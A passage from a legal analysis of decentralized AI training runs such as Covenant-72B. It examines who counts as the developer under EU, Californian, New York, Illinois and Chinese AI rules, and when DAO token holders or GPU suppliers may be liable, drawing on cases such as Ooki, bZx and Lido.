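| Body | Legal form and home | Governing law | Main powers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prime Intellect, Inc. | Corporation with headquarters in San Francisco; reportedly incorporated in Delaware | Unconfirmed | Coordinated the INTELLECT runs |
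| Nous Research, Inc. | Delaware corporation | California, for its customer services | Screened compute for Psyche's test network and trains its own models there |
| Psyche Foundation | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Covenant AI | Company, according to The Block; country unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Coordinated Covenant-72B |
| Opentensor Foundation | Foundation; country unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Employs the holders of Bittensor's upgrade keys |
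| Rao Foundation | Foundation; country unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Develops Bittensor's core software and runs its authority nodes |

The missing entry for Covenant AI matters most, because Covenant AI coordinated the largest of these runs. An authority could contact Dare, a named founder. But it can't tell from a founder's name which company employed the team or signed its contracts, and the founder may live outside the country where the company is registered.

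### How the test can go wrong

A project's formal owner may make none of the decisions about it. For example, a company might move its project's name and code to a foundation in a small offshore jurisdiction while its own engineers go on choosing the data and running the validator. A search for the owner would lead to the foundation, whose directors might know nothing about the training, but a search for whoever holds the six powers would still lead to the company.

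Formal ownership of Bittensor is weak evidence of who coordinates it. The copyright notice on its code names the Opentensor Foundation and someone called Yuma Rao, but the license lets anyone copy and alter the code, so the copyright gives the holders hardly any control over how people use it. Nobody has publicly disclosed who owns the trademark. Control of the upgrade keys is far better evidence, because whoever holds them decides which version of the code the network runs.

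Shared powers cause a different problem, because each body can truthfully say that another was responsible for something. During Covenant-72B, Covenant AI could say that it did not control the payments, and Opentensor could say that it did not design the model. The run still had a leader, since Covenant AI made nearly all the decisions that shaped the model. The Triumvirate could interrupt the network but may never have used that power against the run. An investigator should record these two roles separately, because questions about why the model behaves as it does should go to Covenant AI, while a request to cut off the contributors' pay would have had to go to the Triumvirate.

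The coordinator can also change during a run. Covenant AI left after finishing its model, but if it had left halfway, someone else could have resumed the run from a saved copy. The model would then have had two coordinators in succession, so every answer in the test needs a date. Lock-based ownership could make such changes routine, since investors could move their support to a new team during training.

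### If the plans for full decentralization succeeded

Bittensor plans to replace its authority nodes with nominated proof of stake, in which token holders back the operators they trust and the blockchain selects operators according to that backing. The change would come with voting recorded on the blockchain, and Blockworks reports a target of roughly a year. In June 2026 Steeves published a roadmap with a target of full decentralization around December 2027.

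These are targets, and Prime Intellect's move away from its 2024 plans is a reason for caution about them. But outsiders could check whether Bittensor had kept its promise by seeing whether the upgrade keys still worked and whether a small group could still choose who adds blocks.

If the plan succeeded, two signatures would no longer be enough to pause the network or rewrite its rules. Control might still be concentrated, because voting power would presumably depend on token holdings and a few large holders could act together. An authority that wanted the rules changed would have to persuade or compel enough holders, and might know them only by their blockchain addresses.

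Runs on such a network could still have coordinators. Blockworks describes each subnet as having an owner who is responsible for operating it, and the plan to decentralize the blockchain does not remove that role. A group like Covenant AI could still choose the data, write the training code, run the validator and publish the weights, even if nobody controlled the network. Nous intends to open Psyche to anyone eventually, but each run there would still need someone to specify the model and supply the text.

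Steeves's "headless" subnets would go further by removing the owner. Teutonic may be an early step in this direction, because a statistical test picks the winning model. But people wrote that test, set the winning margin and chose the data for the comparison. If they can still change those rules, they are coordinators in much the same sense as Covenant AI was. If they give up that power completely, they can still be identified as the people who started the contest, but they can no longer stop it or correct a mistake. Only the contributors who train the models and the token holders who pay them would then make decisions.

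## Who counts as the developer under AI laws

Covenant AI is the party most likely to be responsible for Covenant-72B under the AI laws of the European Union, California, New York and Illinois, because those laws apply to whoever starts the training or releases the model, not to whoever owns the GPUs. At the model's present size, Covenant AI has two main duties in the EU and none in the three American states. Even if the run had been 250 times larger, Covenant AI would probably have faced no civil penalties from those states unless its revenue exceeded $500 million.

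### The provider under the EU AI Act

In the EU, the duties fall on a model's "provider", which the European Commission defines as the entity that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Because the definition includes having a model developed, a collective's coordinator can't avoid the duties merely because strangers' computers did the training. The AI Act's own definition covers people, companies, public authorities and any "other body", so a group that never incorporated isn't automatically excluded. An entity that gives its model away for free can still be a provider.

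The Act applies to developers outside the EU who release a model there. A model is on the EU market once it is available there, even if only as a download. Covenant AI can therefore be a provider without an office or a paying customer in Europe.

Hosts and contributors are much less likely to count as the developer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository remains the provider, so Hugging Face did not become the provider of Covenant-72B by hosting it. Contributors normally release nothing under their own names.

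Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes its model from distribution and use in the EU, and another company builds the model into a product that it sells there, that company becomes the model's provider. This rule wouldn't apply to Covenant-72B, because its Apache license permits use anywhere.

### The consortium rule

One example in the guidelines closely fits a collective. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that when different actors develop a model for a consortium or collaboration and the model goes on the market, the provider is typically the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. The Future of Life Institute adds that the answer depends on the facts and on the contracts between the members.

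Covenant AI, the coordinator, is probably the developer of Covenant-72B. It designed the model, chose the data, set the rules for accepting work and published the result under a name that includes its own. The two colleagues at Mila shared in the research, but that alone wouldn't make Mila a coordinator. Contracts may not help much, since people who join a permissionless run may never have signed an agreement on who owns the model or who speaks for the group.

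Prime Intellect made the main decisions in the INTELLECT runs itself, so the company is the more plausible provider. If contributors had owned the model together and voted on its release, as Prime Intellect planned in 2024, the Commission would have had a reason to treat the group as the provider.

It is much less clear how a consortium without a legal form would carry out a provider's duties. A group of universities with a written agreement can choose someone to keep the records and deal with regulators, but the holders of seventy blockchain accounts cannot easily do the same. The consortium rule alone also doesn't determine whether each account holder would be liable for all of a fine, a share of it, or nothing. The Commission probably had ordinary research partnerships in mind.

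### What open weights change in the EU

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, supplying documentation to companies that build on the model, and, if they are outside the EU, appointing an authorized representative there. The European Commission attaches three conditions. The license must allow access, use, modification and distribution without monetization, the weights and information about the model's architecture and use must be public, and the model must not be in the systemic-risk category. The provider must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

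Covenant-72B seems to qualify. The monetization condition appears to concern access to the model, and nobody has to pay to use it, although contributors earned tokens for training it. The training summary shouldn't be difficult to write, because Lidin and colleagues describe the data in some detail, but their paper might not satisfy the Commission's template.

Pluralis could lose these exemptions if it succeeds in stopping contributors from extracting usable parts of a model, because the weights would then not be public. It might therefore have more paperwork to do in the EU than the developer of a model that anyone can download.

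Covenant AI is exempt from appointing an EU representative because it published its weights. This is awkward for regulators, since a representative would give the Commission someone inside the EU to contact. That would be particularly useful here because Covenant AI's country of registration is unconfirmed.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2, 2026. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, it can also request information, evaluate a model and require measures to reduce risks. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage overtakes the fixed amount only when turnover exceeds

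$$\frac{€15\text{ million}}{0.03} = €500\text{ million}$$

so for all the start-ups discussed here the maximum would be €15 million. That would be a very large sum for a small coordinator, though the Commission could impose less.

Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. This extension would cover INTELLECT-1 if it counts as general-purpose at all. Covenant-72B came out in March 2026, too late to qualify.

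### California's frontier developer

SB 53 puts its duties on the "frontier developer". The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a person who has trained, or "initiated the training of", a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use more computing power than the threshold. Initiating training accurately describes what a coordinator does, and it doesn't require owning a GPU.

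The compute test is harder to apply, because it refers to the computing power that the *person* used. If 20 contributors equally shared a run of $10^{26}$ operations, each would have used $5 \times 10^{24}$, a twentieth of the threshold, so none would be a frontier developer alone. If the coordinator argued that it had used almost no computing power because its own machines only checked the contributors' work, a court would probably disagree. Companies that rent all their GPUs from a cloud provider plainly use the computing power they rent, and a coordinator that directs other people's machines to train its own model is in much the same position. The act also instructs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes.

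SB 53 doesn't define "person", and its definitions don't expressly cover a group acting in concert. If a run had no coordinator, a court would have to decide from California's general definitions whether an informal group could be a frontier developer. The act also has no clause on developers outside the state. Releasing a model to Californians is the most obvious connection to California, but the usual constitutional limits on a state's power over conduct elsewhere would still apply.

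The act has two levels of duties. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new model, listing a website, a way to contact the developer, the model's intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, which the act defines by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident.

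A large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish and follow a detailed safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its own models internally. Only the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, which apply only to large developers and can reach $1 million per violation. A small coordinator above the compute threshold would therefore have some duties but face no civil penalty for ignoring them.

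Small developers do have one enforceable duty, which is not to punish employees who work on safety risks for reporting a serious danger. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, points out that these employees can sue over retaliation. But an anonymous contributor who noticed something dangerous during a run would probably not be protected, because the duty covers employees.

The definition of deployment covers publishing weights, but not giving someone the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. That exception suits decentralized training. In a run like Covenant-72B, every contributor receives the complete model every 21 minutes, and the coordinator wouldn't need a new transparency report each time. If the coordinator also published intermediate versions for anyone to use, as Covenant AI did, the duty to publish a report might begin with the first of them.

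### New York's wider definition of a person

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's definitions but adds a definition of "person" that includes companies, partnerships, associations and any "group of persons acting in concert". Contributors who knowingly trained a model together might therefore count as one frontier developer, with their computing power added together, even if they had no coordinator. They could contest this, since strangers who follow published rules for pay may not be acting in concert in the sense a court would require.

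The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. One contributor with GPUs in the state might be enough for a model to count as partly developed there, and the coordinator of a permissionless run can't always know where its contributors are. A coordinator abroad could therefore come under the act without intending to, although New York would have to find the coordinator and enforce a judgment against it.

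The main duties resemble California's, but the deadline for reporting most critical safety incidents is 72 hours. Large developers must also file a statement that identifies their main office, their significant owners and three contacts. An investigator lacks this information about Covenant AI and the Bittensor foundations, but again only developers with more than $500 million in revenue have to file the statement.

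That revenue test was a late change. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A compute test would have been more likely to cover a collective with many GPUs and little income.

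Both states add the revenue of a developer's "affiliates" to its own. Affiliates are people or companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. Nvidia's revenue would count toward Prime Intellect's or Nous's total only if Nvidia controlled that company, and an investment alone doesn't establish control.

New York's revenue test could also work against a collective. The act doesn't explain how to calculate a group's revenue, but if a group acting in concert is the developer, its revenue might include every member's, and a single large company could take it over $500 million. Oracle, for example, supplied computing for Nous's first public test in 2024. A company that sells GPU time to anyone who pays could reasonably deny being part of a group, but this would be harder for one that joined for a share of the model.

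### Illinois and the federal government

In 2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315 as closely following the definitions and thresholds in California and New York. Its main addition is an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that only developers with more than $500 million in revenue need one. The enacted text is worth checking for New York's wording on groups, which California's act lacks and which could decide a case about a run without a coordinator.

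*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The order did not repeal any of them, and lawyers dispute how far the executive branch can override state law without Congress.

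The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would not affect any decentralized run so far, because it covers only developers training models above $10^{26}$ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As introduced in July, it would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as incident reporting. In November one sponsor proposed letting stronger state laws survive. The bill would have to start again in the new Congress in January 2027, so a coordinator can't rely on it to remove the state duties.

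### China's rules for public services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, impose duties on any organization or individual that uses the technology to provide a service to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The measures don't cover research and development unless it leads to a public service.

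A foreign collective that only publishes weights therefore probably has nothing to file in China. If a Chinese company built a public chatbot on Covenant-72B, that company would be the provider. If the collective offered a chatbot to people in China from abroad without following the rules, the regulator could have the service blocked. The rules cover public services and have no training threshold, so making Covenant-72B larger would not change any of this. China has added AI rules since 2023, and anyone planning a service there would need to check the current ones.

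### Covenant-72B at three sizes

The table shows how these laws apply to the real run and to two hypothetical runs with the same organization, license and revenue, assuming that Covenant AI earns less than $500 million a year.

| Law | As trained, $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | 25 times larger, $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ | 250 times larger, $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Copyright policy and training summary | All duties for systemic-risk models, unless the Commission accepts a rebuttal | The same |
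| California SB 53 | None | None | Transparency and incident reports; no civil penalty |
| New York RAISE Act | None | None | The same two reports, if the model has a link to New York; no civil penalty unless the group's combined revenue counts |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | None | Probably much like California |
| China's 2023 measures | None for publishing weights | None | None |

If Covenant-72B were 25 times its actual size, it would lose the EU's open-source exemptions. Covenant AI would have to prepare the technical documentation and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative. It would also have to notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks it found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

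Covenant AI could do most of the testing by itself, as it did the fine-tuning. Security would be much harder. The European Commission requires adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure, but in this design the infrastructure belongs to strangers, each of whom holds a full copy of the model. Even if the developer plans to publish the weights, theft matters because a contributor could release the model before the safety tests are finished. To prevent that, Covenant AI might have to approve its contributors or split the model among them as Pluralis does. Either change would give it more control over the run.

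It might avoid these duties by rebutting the presumption of systemic risk, since $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP is only about a fiftieth of Epoch AI's estimate for the largest models of 2025. The argument would be quite strong if the model's test scores were also far behind theirs. The duties would apply until the Commission accepted the argument.

### Whether the definitions are enough

One argument for keeping the current definitions is that somebody has to start every run. A person chooses the model's design, writes the software and announces the start, and the phrases "initiated the training" and "has one developed" cover those acts regardless of who owns the hardware. New York can treat a group as one developer, and the EU can treat the consortium itself as the developer as a fallback. All the well-documented runs so far also have a named company or research organization in charge. A new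 legal category for leaderless runs would address a problem that no regulator has yet faced, and coordinators might use it to claim that their own runs have no leader.

This is convincing for Covenant-72B and the INTELLECT runs, but less so for a contest between contributors, such as Teutonic. While the organizers still control the rules, it is fair to say that they had the model developed. But suppose they started a small contest, gave up control and never intended to reach $10^{26}$ operations. If later contributors took the total past that threshold, the organizers would not have used or intended to use that much compute, and each contributor might have used only a small part of it. It would then be hard to identify a frontier developer under California's law. New York's law might treat the contributors as a group, if competing with one another still counts as acting in concert.

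A second difficulty is that a person or group may fit the definition of a developer but be unable to carry out the duties, which require someone who can test the model, correct it and find out about incidents. An organizer who has truly given up control can do little of this, and a group of anonymous contributors has no obvious person to answer a regulator's letter.

For now, the revenue test leaves a larger gap in the American laws than the definitions do. A collective can have an identifiable coordinator, cross the compute threshold and still face no civil penalty, because its contributors supplied the hardware and it didn't need revenue to pay for it. California's legislature recognized part of this problem when it wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. New York may be able to act sooner, because its AI office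 can make rules under the RAISE Act and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could specify who reports on behalf of a group, but it probably couldn't extend the civil penalties to small developers without a new law.

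## When token holders and DAO members are liable

A person can owe money for what a training network does without being its developer under any AI law. In the United States, people who run a business together for profit are partners unless they have formed another kind of organization, and a creditor can make any one partner pay the partnership's whole debt. Since 2023, American courts have let such claims proceed against people and firms that held DAO tokens. The rulings described here came either before trial or after nobody defended the DAO, so they settle less than they may appear to. Under current law, a small holder who takes no part in a project faces much less risk of liability than a large investor who helps run it.

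### Partnerships that nobody registered

Under California's partnership statute, which the courts applied in the bZx and Lido cases below, two or more persons who "carry on as coowners a business for profit" are partners, even if they didn't intend to be and never signed or registered anything. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (S.D. Cal. 2023), Judge Larry Burns listed three kinds of evidence that a partnership exists: a right to take part in management, a sharing of profits and losses, and contributions of money, property or work. The right to take part in management is nearly essential, while profit sharing helps to prove a partnership but isn't required.

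An unincorporated association is a looser category that covers people who have joined for a common purpose, commercial or not. If a DAO is an association, a regulator can sue and fine it under its own name, but its members aren't automatically liable. In California, for example, members of a nonprofit association don't owe its debts merely because they belong to it. A claimant who expects the DAO's treasury to be empty will therefore prefer to prove a partnership, because partners are liable "jointly and severally".

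Suppose a court enters a $10 million judgment against a partnership with 70 members, about as many as the accounts that trained Covenant-72B. The treasury is empty and the claimant can find only two of the members. Each of those two owes the full $10 million, and the claimant can collect from either or both in any proportion, up to $10 million in total. If all the members have equal shares, each should bear about $143,000, so a member who paid the whole judgment could ask the other 69 for about $9.86 million. But 68 of them are known only by their account names, so the two who can be found will probably bear the whole loss.

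Holding few tokens does not reduce what a partner owes the claimant, though it may affect how the partners split the debt among themselves. But new partners generally aren't personally liable for debts the partnership had before they joined.

### Ooki DAO

Ooki DAO ran a platform for leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices. bZeroX LLC had operated the platform until August 2021, when its founders handed control to token holders. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator for this kind of trading, sued the DAO for operating without registration and failing to check customers' identities.

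The federal commodities law applies to any "person", which it defines to include associations. In the Northern District of California's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), Judge William Orrick found that the DAO was an unincorporated association under both state and federal definitions. He had jurisdiction because the DAO offered its platform to Americans, token holders had voted while in the United States, and the founders had acted for the DAO there. He set a penalty of $643,542, based on the $214,514 the law allowed for each of three violations, and ordered the website removed. The order also applied to any company hosting the site or registering its domain name (CFTC, 2023).

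This was a default judgment because nobody appeared for the DAO, although Orrick found that the CFTC had served the legal papers properly and that the DAO knew about the lawsuit. He therefore assumed that the CFTC's factual claims were true, and he declined to adopt the agency's proposed findings of fact. Four outside parties, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, filed legal arguments in opposition. The judgment is against the DAO itself and doesn't decide whether any individual holder must pay the penalty.

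The members had a good reason not to appear in court. Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the asset manager Grayscale, explained in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* that anyone who defended the DAO would have identified themselves as a member and might have become personally liable. A training network without a registered entity could face the same problem, since the people best able to explain how it works would take the greatest risk by appearing.

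### The bZx customers

In November 2021, a hacker sent a phishing email to a developer on the same platform and stole about $55 million. The platform's DAO, then called bZx, approved a compensation plan that the victims said would take thousands of years to repay them. Nineteen customers, who had together lost $1.7 million, sued for negligence and argued that the token holders were all partners.

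Burns refused to dismiss the partnership claim in March 2023. At that stage a judge must assume that the customers' factual allegations are true, so he found only that their theory was plausible enough to pursue. Token holders could propose and vote on hiring, policy and spending, including payments to themselves from the treasury. Burns thought this was enough to treat every token holder as a possible partner. Co-founder Kyle Kistner and two investment firms stayed in the case because the customers alleged that all three had taken part in decisions open only to token holders. Burns dismissed the claims against two other companies because the customers had not alleged that either held tokens, helped to manage the DAO or shared its profits.

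The defendants objected that every token holder could now face unlimited personal liability, which they called a radical change in partnership law. Burns replied that the founders could have given the DAO limited liability but chose to leave it unregistered. Kistner had said on a public call that if regulators came, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community". Handing control to the community was supposed to protect the business from regulators, but it also left the people behind it without the protection of an LLC.

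### The investors in Lido

The lawsuit against Lido DAO is the most useful case for anyone who funds a training network, because the DAO's investors were large American firms. Lido pools its customers' Ether, a cryptocurrency, and deposits it to earn rewards for verifying transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. It keeps 5 percent of the rewards. One of its founders lived in Cyprus, another lived in a remote Australian territory, and the third's whereabouts were unknown. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens on an exchange in 2023 and sold them at a loss. He sued the DAO for selling unregistered securities and sued four investors as its partners.

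In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), Judge Vince Chhabria of the Northern District of California let the claims proceed against three of the four investors. He accepted a narrower theory than Burns had, in which only those able to "meaningfully participate" in running the business are partners.

- Paradigm bought 100 million tokens, a tenth of the total. Samuels alleged that it had guided Lido's development and written some of its code.
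- Andreessen Horowitz bought $70 million worth and announced that it would take part in governance.
- Dragonfly bought $25 million worth, voted to let itself buy more, and said it looked forward to being more active. Chhabria called this a closer case.
- Robot Ventures bought an unknown number of tokens and one of its founders praised the project. Samuels alleged no part in governance, so Chhabria dismissed the claim, though he left Samuels free to ask to restore it if evidence turned up.

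Dolphin CL, a company that disclaimed any connection to Lido, argued that Lido was only software and that nobody could sue it. Chhabria answered that the group described in the complaint held votes, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 people. He also distinguished the code, which anyone could copy, from the group operating one copy of it. Some defenders of decentralized training might make Dolphin CL's argument about a training protocol. By Chhabria's reasoning, though, publishing the training software under an open license would not protect the people who used it to run a business.

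This too was a ruling on the pleadings. Chhabria said evidence might show that the partnership was smaller, perhaps only the founders, or larger, perhaps everyone who held a token. In September 2025 the court ruled that the right to move the dispute to private arbitration had been lost through delay (Donoho, 2025, *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025*). That decision affects where the case continues but doesn't address who belonged to the partnership.

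The same is true of the Ninth Circuit's *Houghton v. Polychain Alchemy, LLC* (2025), which arose from a similar suit over Compound DAO. The court held that an Andreessen Horowitz company had waived any right to arbitrate by litigating for 20 months. It also held that the company could not invoke the arbitration clause in a plaintiff's agreement with the exchange where she had bought her tokens, because the company had never signed that agreement. The decision is unpublished, so it isn't binding precedent, and the judges did not consider who was a partner. Anyone relying on *Lido* should check the current docket, since that case could settle before anyone decides that question on evidence.

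Neither California judge's ruling binds the other judge or any other court. If a later judge followed Burns, buying a single voting token could make someone a partner. Chhabria's approach makes more sense for large networks, because a person with 132 tokens out of a billion has no practical say in the business. But it is harder to apply, because a holder can't easily know in advance how many tokens, or how much involvement, would make them a partner.

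### What a legal wrapper protects

The usual remedy is a legal wrapper, an organization that can own property, sign contracts and owe debts in its own name. As Burns noted, California does not treat a group as a partnership if it was formed under a different organizational law. According to Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners*, Tennessee, Utah and Wyoming have passed laws that limit liability for DAOs. Wyoming's version of the limited liability company is called the DAO LLC, according to JD Supra's *DAO or Dare*. Wyoming later added the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA. California has no equivalent because a bill to create one died in the legislature, according to *Is A DAO A General Partnership, Unincorporated Association, Or Nothing At All?*

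| Wrapper | Whom it protects | What the group gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wyoming DUNA | Members, who don't owe the association's debts merely by belonging | It needs at least 100 members and a nonprofit purpose. It can pay people for work but can't distribute profits as dividends. |
| Marshall Islands DAO company | Members, much as in an ordinary limited liability company | It has to register through a local agent, and some of the people behind it have to prove their identity. |
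| Cayman foundation company | The people who act through the foundation; token holders only indirectly | It has named directors and a licensed local secretary. |
| Swiss foundation | The people who act through the foundation; token holders only indirectly | It has a named board, an entry in a public register, a fixed purpose and government supervision. |

A DUNA would suit a run like Covenant-72B fairly well, because the finished model was free and contributors received tokens for work. The roughly 70 contributors would be too few to form one on their own, so the token holders would have to be members as well. A DUNA would suit Prime Intellect's 2024 plan badly, because that plan promised contributors a share in the models' benefits.

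Foundations offer token holders weaker protection. Token holders aren't normally members of a Cayman or Swiss foundation, so a court could find that the foundation is one organization and the token holders are a separate partnership. In the similar Lido case, the founders had set up companies to run a website, and Dolphin argued that these companies showed there was no partnership. Chhabria rejected the argument because the companies had disclaimed control of the DAO in their own documents. A foundation protects holders best when it employs the staff, owns the accounts and runs the business itself. The Psyche, Opentensor and Rao foundations would have to meet the same test.

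A wrapper can't prevent a lawsuit. The Dfinity Foundation, a Swiss not-for-profit, had to defend a securities claim in California over its governance tokens. It won without a trial, and an appeals court upheld the result in January 2026, according to Cravath's *Dfinity's Appellate Win Affirming Summary Judgment in Securities Class Action* (2026), written by the foundation's lawyers. A wrapper also doesn't shield anyone from liability for their own wrongdoing, and forming one after an injury doesn't cancel a debt the members already owe.

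A wrapper helps regulators because it gives them an organization to write to and gives its members less reason to hide. But the organization may have very little money, so a claimant with a large judgment might recover more from an unregistered group that happened to include one rich investor.

### Applying the tests to Bittensor

Bittensor's token holders have less formal power than the holders in either California case. They cannot vote on the network's rules, and foundation employees hold the upgrade keys. In the Ooki case, Judge Orrick relied on the fact that token holders controlled the keys through their votes. According to Blockworks, TAO holders can still steer new tokens towards a subnet, but only by staking their TAO in it.

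| Position | Share of the gains | Votes | Control over a run | Risk of being a partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holder of unstaked TAO | A rise in the price | None | None | Low |
| Holder who stakes TAO in a subnet | Staking rewards and a rise in the price | None, but the stake helps to direct new tokens | Can increase or reduce a project's funding | Low for a small stake, higher for a large holder who works with the team |
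| Subnet owner | A share of the subnet's new tokens | None on the network's rules | Runs the project | High if several people or firms own the subnet together |
| Venture investor with tokens | Staking rewards and a rise in the price | Depends on the token | Depends on the investor's role | Low if it only buys, much higher if it helps to manage |

Staking is the hardest of these to classify. A claimant could compare it to the bZx holders' votes on how to spend their treasury, since the new tokens pay everyone who works on a run. The stakers could answer that putting money into a project one likes is ordinary investing, which seems a better argument for small stakes. A holder whose stake is large enough to decide whether a subnet succeeds or fails, and who is in regular contact with its owner, would look more like the Lido investors.

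A claimant can usually hold a subnet owner liable without relying on partnership law. Covenant AI, for example, made the decisions about Covenant-72B, so a claimant would sue it for its own acts. If it is a company, as The Block describes it, its shareholders are normally protected from its debts. Partnership law matters when a team never incorporated, because each member could then be liable for the full amount. It also matters when two companies ran the subnet together, since California law allows a corporation to be a partner.

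The distinction between Robot Ventures and Paradigm gives investors a practical guide. A fund that only buys and holds tokens has a reasonable defense, but one that lends engineers, shapes the design and announces that it will help with governance creates evidence against itself. Crypto investors advertise these same services. Paradigm also led Nous Research's 2025 funding round. Nous is a corporation, so shares in it would not make Paradigm liable for its debts. But Paradigm could be liable if it held voting tokens in the Psyche network and helped to run the network, and no wrapper covered the network.

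A claimant would also have to show that the group was in business for profit. Covenant AI gave the model away, which helps the defense, but the subnet earned tokens, and the case against Lido continued even though Lido had not yet paid its holders any profits. The court would first have to decide which law applies. California law applied to Lido partly because none of the parties asked for another. Parties to a dispute over Bittensor, whose foundations have no confirmed home jurisdiction, might well ask for a different law.

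Proving that a group is a partnership would only determine who pays its debts. Someone must first show that the group owes one. The claims in these cases concerned trading rules, a hack and token sales. A similar claim against a training network would most likely come from people who lost money on its token, and they could sue even if the model had harmed no one. They would have to show that the token was a security, which Donoho describes as still hotly contested for many tokens. Someone injured by the model would have a harder case than the bZx customers, who had put their money on a platform that promised to keep it safe. A stranger hurt by another person's misuse of a downloaded model has no such relationship with the people who trained it.

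### Whether token holders are more like shareholders

Most token holders do not think of themselves as running a business. They buy on an exchange, can sell within minutes and have never met one another. The same is true of shareholders, who are not personally liable, and a person who buys TAO to pay the network's fees looks more like a customer than an owner.

Shareholders have limited liability because their company is registered as a corporation. The law grants this protection in return for a public record and an organization that creditors can sue. Token holders in an unregistered DAO also have tradable stakes, but no registration. They need to argue instead that they don't manage anything, which is often a stronger argument.

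Lido's investors argued that a partnership admits new members only if all the existing partners consent, whereas anyone can buy a token. The consent rule comes from California's partnership statute, but Chhabria treated it as a default that partners can change, even by an unspoken agreement. Because the founders had designed Lido so that token buyers could take part, he inferred that the founders had agreed to accept them as partners. Two of the investors also argued that a partner must have ultimate control of the business. Chhabria replied that the partnership as a whole must have that control, but each partner needs only a right to join in managing the business.

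His answer on consent is good enough for a preliminary ruling but may be hard to prove at trial. Lido's founders plausibly accepted Paradigm, since they created all the tokens and large blocks went to selected firms, but it is much harder to argue that they accepted every stranger who later bought a token on an exchange. The argument for consent would be even weaker for Bittensor, because Blockworks reports that TAO launched without reserving tokens for anyone, so no founder picked the first large holders in that way.

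Small holders got some protection when Chhabria rejected the investors' argument that Samuels had become a partner by buying tokens and so was equally to blame. He rejected it because nothing suggested that Samuels had helped run the business. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, warns that making later buyers responsible for a DAO's old debts would discourage people from buying tokens at all.

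Bittensor's token holders can argue fairly well today that they are passive, but this will become harder if the network introduces on-chain voting as planned. Voting on spending and rules would put them in a position close to that of the bZx holders. A network that wants its holders to govern it without becoming partners would need to set up a legal wrapper before voting starts.

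## When people who supply GPUs are liable

Someone who lends or rents GPUs to a training run is unlikely to be liable for harm that a stranger later causes with the finished model. Copyright is a greater risk, because a contributor's machine may download and store copyrighted text. None of the court decisions below involved someone who supplied GPUs for AI training, so the conclusions here are extrapolated from general rules.

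Contributors differ mainly in how much they know about the run and whether they chose to join it.

- A cloud company rents GPUs to any customer who pays, and normally doesn't look at what they run.
- An owner lists spare GPUs on a marketplace, which finds the customers.
- An unpaid volunteer picks a project and donates computing power, as thirty providers did for INTELLECT-1.
- A peer paid in tokens picks a run, installs its software and earns more when the validator scores its work highly, as in Covenant-72B.

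A peer can rent a GPU from a cloud company, so the same GPU can have two suppliers. The peer, not the cloud company, then decides to join the run.

People who supply GPUs they don't own also need the owner's permission. Georgia prosecuted a college technician who had installed a volunteer-computing program on the college's machines, and in 2002 he accepted a year's probation. The case concerned his use of the college's equipment, not what the project did with the results. An employee who joined a training run on an employer's cluster without permission would take a similar risk, even if the model were harmless.

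### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, an injured person generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, was careless, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Suppose a criminal downloads Covenant-72B, uses it to plan an attack, and injures a bystander, who then sues one of the contributors.

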